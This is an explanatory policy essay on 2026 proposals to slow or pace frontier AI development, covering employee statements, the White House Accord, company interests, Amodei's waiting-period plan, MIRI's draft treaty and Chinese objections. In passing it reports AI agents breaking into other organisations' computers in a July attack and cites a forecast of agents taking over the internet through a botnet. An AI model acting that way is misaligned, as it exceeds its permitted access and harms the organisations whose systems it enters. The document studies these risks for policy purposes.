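Leo Gao of OpenAI wants an actual slowdown. He compares the race to build self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writes, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google expects deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good. He signed because governments might attempt it anyway, and he would rather they have a plan than improvise one in a crisis.

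Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, does not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research is the right thing to pace. He hopes that any new powers will not be "expansive or excessive". Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, warns that society might not be ready for the speed of progress and that the risks will be unprecedented. He proposes developing AI responsibly and thoughtfully, but does not mention pacing or governments in his comment.

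John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement to help create common knowledge. A researcher may privately favour slowing down but assume that nobody at other companies would agree. Once a thousand people sign the same text, everyone can see that the others have doubts, and knows that everyone else can see it too. The statement could achieve this even if the government ignored it. Schulman would also like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved, whereas Francesca Surraco of Anthropic argues that voluntary commitments are not enough and wants binding regulation now.

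They also disagree about China. Michael Thiessen of Google thinks China has shown a desire to cooperate on safety and that Americans should work with it. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its advantage and not slow down while competitors continue. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded that signing did not amount to agreement. If Washington proposed a treaty that let inspectors halt large training runs for six months, Gao would probably welcome it, Achiam might call it excessive, and Moore would want to know how anyone would enforce it in China.

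### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies that train and deploy frontier models make four commitments under it, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

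- to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not break into other systems
- to have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults
- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the controls as well
- to have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

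The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

The accord's commitments are voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that dismissed its auditor might be embarrassed, but it would not be fined. The signatories accept that making the commitments law may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", but according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the job as finished.

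Some of the commitments were not new. OpenAI's board, for example, had had a safety committee since 2024, but the company's staff still took eleven days to notice what its agents were doing in July. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before any of the company's models broke into other organisations' computers. An internal team can do little if executives ignore it. The fourth commitment might help, because the team would also report to directors, but only if the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

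The signatories say they want a positive future for "the American people and the world", but they make no promises to other governments and propose no international body or joint standard. Trump apparently wanted it that way. The same morning, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Three days earlier he had told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," as quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Amodei signed the accord even though it lacks the international effort requested in the July statement, which he had also signed.

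### Where the companies disagree

On 2 June, before the July attack, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would make recent and pending state laws national, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Amodei wants outside evaluation to be compulsory at every frontier company. Meta has been less willing to accept rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. These choices reveal more about the companies than their signatures on the accord do, because the European law behind the code provides for fines.

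All six companies accept some outside testing, but they have not settled who should do it or who may read the results. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House agreed on a separate voluntary framework with the largest companies and kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller AI developers. Small developers have good reason to worry about rules that their largest competitors helped to negotiate, because a safety review that costs Google a negligible $5 million could take a start-up's profit for the year.

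The sharpest dispute is over open-weight models. Moonshot made its Kimi K3 available for download on 27 July 2026, and it rivalled models from OpenAI and Anthropic in performance. Some people in Washington wanted restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies replied that broad restrictions would weaken cyber defences and concentrate power in a few closed providers (*Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Huang also warned officials against banning the Chinese models (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns US officials about banning Chinese open-weight models*, Hess, 2026). OpenAI has released some open models but, like Anthropic, mostly sells access to closed ones.

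Huang is also the most prominent opponent of slowing down. In September he said the United States should develop AI as fast as it can, but not release unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Meanwhile, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were urging Washington to coordinate a slowdown with China. Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", and many in China saw the proposal as an attempt to protect the American lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Anthropic's long-standing support for export controls on chips probably made that suspicion harder to dispel.

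Chinese developers have made fewer public demands of governments, and none of them signed the accord. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous behaviour, so on paper they resemble the American promises. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was clearer about what he wanted from Washington, saying in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China, not money.

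The companies' requests usually suit their businesses, but not always completely.

| Request | Who makes it | What they could gain | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside evaluation | Anthropic | Rivals have to pay for checks that Anthropic already makes | Outsiders may discover and report its mistakes |
| A federal law based on state laws | OpenAI | More predictable rules across the country | A later Congress could make the duties stricter |
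| A slowdown coordinated with China | OpenAI, Anthropic | Less spending on the race and perhaps a longer lead | Sales of the stronger models they postpone |
| No restrictions on open-weight models | Nvidia | More customers who need its chips | Very little, unless an open model causes a disaster |
| Access to advanced chips | DeepSeek | Cheaper and faster training | Very little |

Huang's requests fit Nvidia's interests best. Open models are cheaper to use, so customers have more money left for hardware. A company that runs an open model on its own machines also has to buy or rent chips. In December, Huang gave two House committees a written statement supporting open-weight AI. *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) connects the statement with Nvidia's wish to keep CUDA relevant. CUDA is the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's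 chips, and it makes switching to another manufacturer harder.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had a business reason to want clearer rules that summer. In the two months before the July statement, the Trump administration restricted frontier models with little explanation. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks because of export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A strict law might burden such companies less than officials who can stop a release without warning.

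### Should governments discount these proposals?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf argues that governments should be very suspicious of what Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposes. He accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but thinks good intentions easily give way when so much money is involved. He gives four premises: Anthropic's proposals all benefit Anthropic, the company will revise them when they get in its way, it puts its ambitions before its fears, and monitoring fails without government enforcement. He concludes that the industry should not shape its own regulation.

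The claim that all the proposals benefit Anthropic is plausible for compulsory evaluation but much less certain for pacing. Suppose the leading company's model scores 100 on some test, its rival's scores 80, and both improve by 10 points a month. The rival is two months behind. If both companies halve their speed, the gap is still 20 points, but the rival is now four months behind. If a government instead stops everyone at 110, the leader reaches the limit after one month and the rival catches up after three. Pacing could therefore protect the leader or erase its lead, depending on the design. The July statement does not specify a design, so the Chinese suspicion is reasonable but premature.

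Anthropic has said that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without them, according to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026). This is sensible in one way, since one company's restraint may achieve little if others go ahead. But it also makes the commitment weakest when competition is most intense, which is when other people would most like to rely on it.

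As evidence about ambition, Karpf argues that Amodei is not worried enough to postpone selling Anthropic's shares to the public. According to Basu, the leaked share prospectus sets out a path to a value above $2 trillion and also warns that Anthropic's technology could pose existential risks to humanity. The warning proves little, because companies list everything that might go wrong in such documents so that investors cannot sue them later. But the share sale isn't a good test of how worried a company is either, because a company that can raise the money elsewhere need not slow down at all if it delays the sale. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

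Karpf's strongest argument is about monitoring. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with almost the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them. An evaluator who does similar work alongside much better-paid Anthropic staff may eventually apply for a job there. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

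The Enron case supports Karpf, and it also shows that a legal requirement is not enough. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose and paid the auditor, Andersen. In 2000 Andersen earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body to inspect auditors and by banning them from selling most other services to the companies they audit. Rules for AI should likewise settle who appoints the evaluators, who pays them and who can punish them, as well as whether the law requires them. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can insist on narrow redactions. That is better than Karpf feared, but Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and no law requires it to continue.

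Karpf also goes a little too far when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, since by Karpf's own account Amodei wants evaluation to be mandatory. The fairer complaint is that the government would be enforcing a standard that Anthropic had written and already met. Karpf prefers an approach that governments can take without adopting any company's proposal. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that the agency could use its existing powers much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

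Some of Amodei's critics have interests of their own. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Huang suggested alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks doubles as a sales pitch. He may be right, since frightened customers buy protection. But Huang sells chips to everyone in the AI race, so he has an even clearer reason to call the alarm exaggerated. Ignoring every company with money at stake would mean ignoring both men, and would still not show how dangerous AI is.

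### An interested party can be right

A company's motive for making a claim does not determine whether the claim is true. DuPont, the world's largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, resisted regulation for years before supporting international limits in 1986. It was developing substitutes, and a ban on the old chemicals would create a market for them. DuPont may well have been acting mainly for profit, but it was right that the chemicals needed limits. Governments agreed to limits in the Montreal Protocol a year later, and they did not have to trust DuPont because independent scientists had measured the damage.

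With AI the companies hold most of the evidence, so their sincerity matters more. Imagine that an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a company really fears its own technology. A sincere company would call for regulation 90% of the time, and an insincere one 80% of the time because it makes good publicity. When the company does call for regulation, the official's estimate should rise only to

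0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

Now suppose the company withholds a finished model for three months while its rivals sell theirs. If 40% of sincere companies would do this but only 5% of insincere ones, the estimate rises to

0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 89%

If the company releases the model on time, the estimate falls only to about 39%, because most sincere companies would also have released it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a costly action is much better evidence of sincerity than a speech, and why the lack of one is only moderate evidence of insincerity.

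Several actions would go against a company's interests enough to be evidence that its requests to governments are sincere. A company could give evaluators a right of access that it cannot withdraw, and let them publish without its approval. It could support a law that would hurt it more than its competitors, such as strict limits on the largest training runs. It could also share a valuable safety technique with Chinese developers, who might then sell better products.

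By this standard, the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI presumably lost time when it paused part of its training after the July attack, although it also had a network to repair. Some employees may have taken a personal risk by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which could explain why nearly a quarter of the first signatories were anonymous. But so many of their bosses also signed that the risk can't have been very large.

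Statements against a company's interest deserve extra weight because the company has less reason to make them. In August Huang, whose company makes chips, said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, advice that could have reduced his sales. A few weeks later he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, as Dina (2026) reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The August remark is therefore the more informative of the two.

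A company that gives up a billion dollars because it fears a catastrophe has shown that it sincerely believes in the danger, but it may still be mistaken.

### Why separate safety policies do not make a joint plan

Even if every company kept all its promises, their policies might not work together. Mengesha studied the safety policies published by frontier companies, in which each company describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. OpenAI uses the levels "High" and "Critical", while Anthropic uses numbered safety levels. These policies are mostly about preventing a disaster inside one company, and contain much less about what the company, its suppliers and the government should do together if prevention fails.

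Mengesha blames this gap partly on how the costs and benefits are distributed. Suppose that preparing for a runaway agent costs a company $10 million and prevents $30 million in expected damage, spread equally among ten organisations, including the company. Society gains $20 million overall, but the company spends $10 million to save itself $3 million, so it probably won't prepare. The other nine have the same reason to hope that somebody else pays.

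Uncertainty about what other companies will do makes matters worse. If two companies each promise to withhold a dangerous model unless a competitor has already released one, both promises sound responsible. But if each wrongly suspects that the other is about to release, both may abandon their safeguards, and neither will think it has broken its word. Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate change, in which players could avoid a catastrophe by jointly contributing enough money. Cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed, when players did not know how much was enough.

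Companies can't easily solve this with a private deal, because competitors who agree to slow production risk breaking antitrust law. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned this obstacle when she signed the July statement. Officials can give companies legal permission to coordinate, which is one of the better reasons for them to approach the government.

Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write the scenarios to plan for. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of power grids and hospitals, and government agencies would each record in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. For example, a developer might write that if its agents enter another company's servers, it will disconnect the agents and warn that company within two hours. A cloud provider might promise to suspend the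 developer's accounts within one hour of a warning. The registry's staff could then notice that the developer had not planned to warn the cloud provider.

To discourage empty promises, companies could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Neither the July statement nor the accord includes such a costly signal. It would work only if an independent party could judge whether the conditions for action had been met, and companies would have an incentive to write conditions that would almost never be met. Mengesha acknowledges that some companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios.

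Mengesha considers a worldwide registry unrealistic while governments distrust each other, and suggests starting within one country or between two friendly ones, with procedures that others could adopt later. The regular meetings promised in the White House Accord could be a place to try this, with drills as well as discussions of standards. But a drill limited to the accord's six companies would leave out Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, and Moonshot, whose model was involved in a later incident.

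## Slowing development as a shared goal

Drills and registries prepare people for an AI emergency, while slower development might make one less likely. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several frontier companies said they wanted to slow down, but they and their supporters had very different ideas about how much and for how long.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

The least demanding aim is to build the ability to slow down later. The employees who signed the July statement asked for this, and Anthropic had asked for something similar in June. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the company's hope that the world could have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Scientific American reported that Anthropic loosely modeled the idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company thought a pause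 would hold only if the leading developers all took part and showed credibly that they had slowed down.

Others want pacing now, which means slower progress without a stop. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei has argued for it since September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, likens pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

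The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, wants a conditional pause. Companies would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, and the United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would start again, but as slowly as they could without losing.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares runs, wants a long halt. Nobody would build superintelligence until researchers knew how to do it safely, and that could take decades.

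Many people oppose any slowdown. Trump said the United States must keep its lead over China, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026), and called himself "the Hoax Buster", according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia also wants development to go as fast as possible. Many savers have an interest in fast development too. About 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a third of the country's wealth is in shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

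| Aim | Who wants it | Frontier development now | When the limits would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to slow down later | Signatories of the July statement | Continues at full speed | There are none until somebody uses the ability |
| Pacing now | Amodei, Altman, Musk | Continues more slowly | When safety work has caught up |
| Conditional pause | AI Futures Project | Stops while governments negotiate | When a deal replaces the pause, or when talks fail |
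| Long halt | MIRI | Stops above a set size of training run | When development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| No slowdown | Trump, Huang | Continues as fast as possible | There are none |

Journalists and politicians often treat slowing AI development and pausing it as the same thing. An Axios article, for instance, describes growing momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism". A senator who read that more than 1,200 AI workers wanted to slow down might propose a pause and then find that most of those workers opposed it.

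### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei writes that slowing development made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. He compares looking for dangerous behaviour in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer of 2026, and Hugging Face was attacked in July. He thinks that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, though it is one person's forecast.

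He proposes three steps:

1. Frontier companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee, so that others can confirm that a company is doing what it promised.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
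3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check compliance.

The steps need not come in that order, and Anthropic has already begun the first.

Amodei says that under this plan, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slow down more than that, China pulls ahead. So he also asks Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. On this reasoning, safety work uses up some of the lead, so export controls that lengthen the lead allow more time for that work.

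Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also estimates, as Parekh reports, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the democracies slowed down alone, they could gain a year at best, and they would then have no lead left. A two-year delay would require Chinese cooperation or a much longer lead.

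On 30 November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines an American law based on five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would submit to compulsory testing and accept embedded evaluators. They would wait before using a new model to improve later ones. The government could block a model that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

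Anthropic also took steps on its own, which Amodei describes as experiments. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research to make later models more capable. It postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January and began moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work. It is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

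These steps are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because Anthropic could lose customers over them. But investors didn't seem to expect a large loss. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the suspicion that Anthropic can afford this much caution.

### How much time a waiting period buys

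The legal waiting period would be longer than Anthropic's, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. It would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from speeding out of control.

A 60-day wait would not cost a company 60 days of progress, because its researchers could carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work twice as fast. During the wait they get through as much work as they could have done in 30 days with the new model, so they lose 30 days. For each new model,

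time lost = waiting period × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

If the new model makes research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait delays research by about five days. These delays add up across models, so after several generations the total delay can be longer than a single waiting period.

The AI Futures Project has a much more detailed model of this process, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used it to estimate how far a waiting period would delay two milestones: AI that is as good as the best human AI researchers and can do all of their work, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the model separately to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

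| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland stresses that his figures are medians from wide distributions. The uncertainty is so large partly because nobody knows how much each new generation will speed up research. Under the simple formula, the loss could be five days or thirty, depending on the size of that speedup.

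The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better ones. Officials would also have to decide which research the rule forbids. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

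Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the postponement sounds like a bigger sacrifice than a 14-day wait. The rest of the company's research continues in the meantime, so the run can use better methods when it starts. The group thinks the actual delay will be slightly longer than its model's estimate.

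Even the 60-day wait would therefore gain about four months, well short of Amodei's year or two. Lifland still considers it a good first step and Anthropic's shorter version useful practice. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was much less impressed. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's September plan was like slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the 50 to 85 and repeats that the driver needs to stop. He imagines that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the most dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days of delay, even if all research stopped during each one.

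The AI Futures Project thinks limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research is more promising than blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Officials would find it hard to judge whether a model's safety has kept up, because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

### A treaty against superintelligence

MIRI's proposal goes furthest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of its executive council. Other countries could gain security and access to AI infrastructure by joining, and might face sanctions if they refused. The treaty has to cover every country eventually, because those outside it could catch up with those that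 paused. The paper estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last a couple of years before someone else did.

The main restriction is on the number of computing operations that go into training a model:

- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
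- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model.

These limits are low. The upper one is a tenth of the training threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which triggers extra duties rather than a ban. DeepSeek could not legally retrain its R1 model, released in January 2025, because the training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

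The treaty's ban on some research is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²². Developers could then reach the forbidden level without asking permission, and a few years later they might do it on ordinary computers. The ban would cover work that leads toward superintelligence or undermines the inspections, and it would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

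The treaty has no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and had reached a consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They might also require strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious AI project under global monitoring. The consensus could take a very long time, because researchers disagree so widely about the chance of disaster that some would presumably remain unconvinced after a decade of good results.

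Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction is worse than all of this, and that a superintelligence controlled by one company would threaten freedom more than the inspectors would. They also acknowledge that no government is ready to sign, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel that the United States and China promised in September could perhaps count as one such measure.

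### The case for slowing down together

The people who want a joint slowdown disagree about its length, but they rely on much the same argument:

1. The capabilities of frontier AI are growing faster than people's ability to make it safe.
2. Companies and governments would use extra time well.
3. No company or country will slow down enough by itself.
4. If some agreed to slow down, the others would comply.

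The July attack is the best-known evidence for the first premise, but it supports a different conclusion almost as well. By OpenAI's own account, the usual precautions it had left off could have made the attack far less likely. A critic can say that the company needed better security and that slower progress would have made no difference. Amodei replies that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, because others, including Anthropic, have had similar but milder incidents. That is a fair point, since several companies are unlikely to have made the same careless mistake by chance.

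The growing use of AI in AI research is a stronger reason to accept the premise. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, Axios reports. Writing code is only part of research, and people still choose most of the questions. But if AI takes over more of the work, capabilities could improve in weeks while people would still need months to check them. AI could also speed up safety research, but someone would have to check that work too.

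Some sceptics point out that the people calling for a slowdown have raised false alarms before. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* describes its author's worry in 2019 about GPT-2, a language model that now seems quaint. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence, but they tell us little about systems that have since broken into other companies' computers.

On the second premise, Amodei argues that researchers now have something to study with the extra time, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment fails. His critics doubt that a year or two of study would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts but doesn't really argue that careful work can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them very small would take many years.

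Companies could also use a slowdown badly. They might improve their algorithms and stockpile chips, then leap ahead as soon as it ended. MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but Amodei's waiting period would not. A company could make it more believable that it would use the time well by announcing in advance what it meant to achieve. Anthropic says it will use the weeks before January to improve its models' alignment and protect them better from theft. If it published the results, outsiders could judge whether the delay had been useful.

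Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of companies that ask governments to slow them down, "They could just stop." No law forces Anthropic or OpenAI to train another model. The usual reply is that stopping alone would achieve very little. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one stopped, another would soon reach the same point and might be less careful. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, gives the same reason for continuing work that he expects to end his own career. He says that if he slacked off, other companies' models would improve anyway and he would still lose his job.

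Sinofsky is still partly right. Anthropic's steps in November show that a company can slow down a little on its own, so the third premise holds only for a slowdown long enough to matter. Any company can also use this reply as an excuse, even one that never wanted to slow down.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump because a Chinese company that is nine months behind could use an American slowdown to catch up. John Strand, who runs a computer security company, said in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

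There are at least three answers to Catalini. Amodei argues that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead allows, so that they lose nothing decisive if China refuses. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause first to show that it is serious. That is a stronger signal, but it uses up the lead during the talks, and arms-control talks often last for years. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. China might sign under threat, but it would then have more reason to cheat.

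The missile treaty that Anthropic took as a model partly supports both sides. After 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other, although they had been enemies for forty years. In 2019 the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. American officials had also complained that the treaty left China free to build the same missiles.

### China's objection

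Chinese officials responded within days to Amodei's September essay calling for an AI slowdown. The foreign ministry said the call came from a "Cold War playbook", and the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that the commerce ministry treated one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

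The slogan has a serious argument behind it. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, accused Amodei of wanting cooperation and containment at once. Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's help, but he also wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models, and to widen the American lead. From Beijing, this looks like a request to slow down alongside a rival that is trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, so it would profit from their difficulties.

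Amodei's defenders can reply that without export controls the democracies would have no lead, and so could not safely slow down. This reply is consistent, but it shows only why the controls are good for the United States, so a Chinese official could accept every step and still have no reason to support them. The two governments could instead bargain over the controls, with Washington relaxing some of them in return for limits that it could check. Amodei rules this out when he says that the United States should maintain export controls while it seeks China's cooperation.

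Amodei's language may have made Chinese cooperation less likely. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times by a freelance policy adviser, argues that China is unlikely to join talks after Amodei called it authoritarian and its lead a "grave danger". The letter cites a study which found that people become less willing to cooperate against a common threat when they hear an adversary described in hostile terms. Chinese officials did join talks less than two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared, but these were with the US government, which had rejected his plan, and nobody announced any discussion of pacing. The talks show that his rhetoric did not prevent contact, but they don't show that Beijing would consider his proposal.

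### Slowing down toward different ends

Suppose the objections fail, and both countries slow down for two years without a serious incident. Researchers come to understand current models much better, but still cannot say whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Meanwhile, Chinese companies catch up with American ones.

A Chinese official might call this an excellent result, since China has reached parity. Amodei would welcome the research but not the loss of the lead. He thinks democracies can slow down only as far as they are ahead, so he would want American companies to speed up again unless China agreed to continue the slowdown. Scher and colleagues would be fairly content with parity, because their treaty gives up the American lead anyway, but they would want the restrictions to stay in force, since nobody yet knew how to build superintelligence safely. All three could have signed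 the same agreement at the start.

There is a safety argument for each of the first two aims. A country with a comfortable lead can delay a dangerous model without needing anyone else's agreement, whereas two countries that are level may each feel unable to wait even a month. But parity makes a joint agreement easier, because neither side has to accept second place. A large lead can also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt their work before the advantage became permanent.

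Bauschard also asks what it means to lead. The United States might have the best model at mathematics while China has more AI in its factories and better robots. Each country could then believe it was behind in the area that mattered most and demand the right to catch up. Liu Shengyu wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone rather than kept by any one country or company, and he especially distrusts Anthropic. A slowdown that left a few closed companies in charge would fail by his standard, however safe their models were.

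Negotiators could leave these final aims out of a treaty, as they often do. They would find it much harder to leave out whether the United States may keep restricting chip sales during the slowdown, whether the country that is behind gets looser limits, and who decides when the slowdown ends. Those who want a lead, those who want parity and those who want proof of safety would each need different clauses on these questions.

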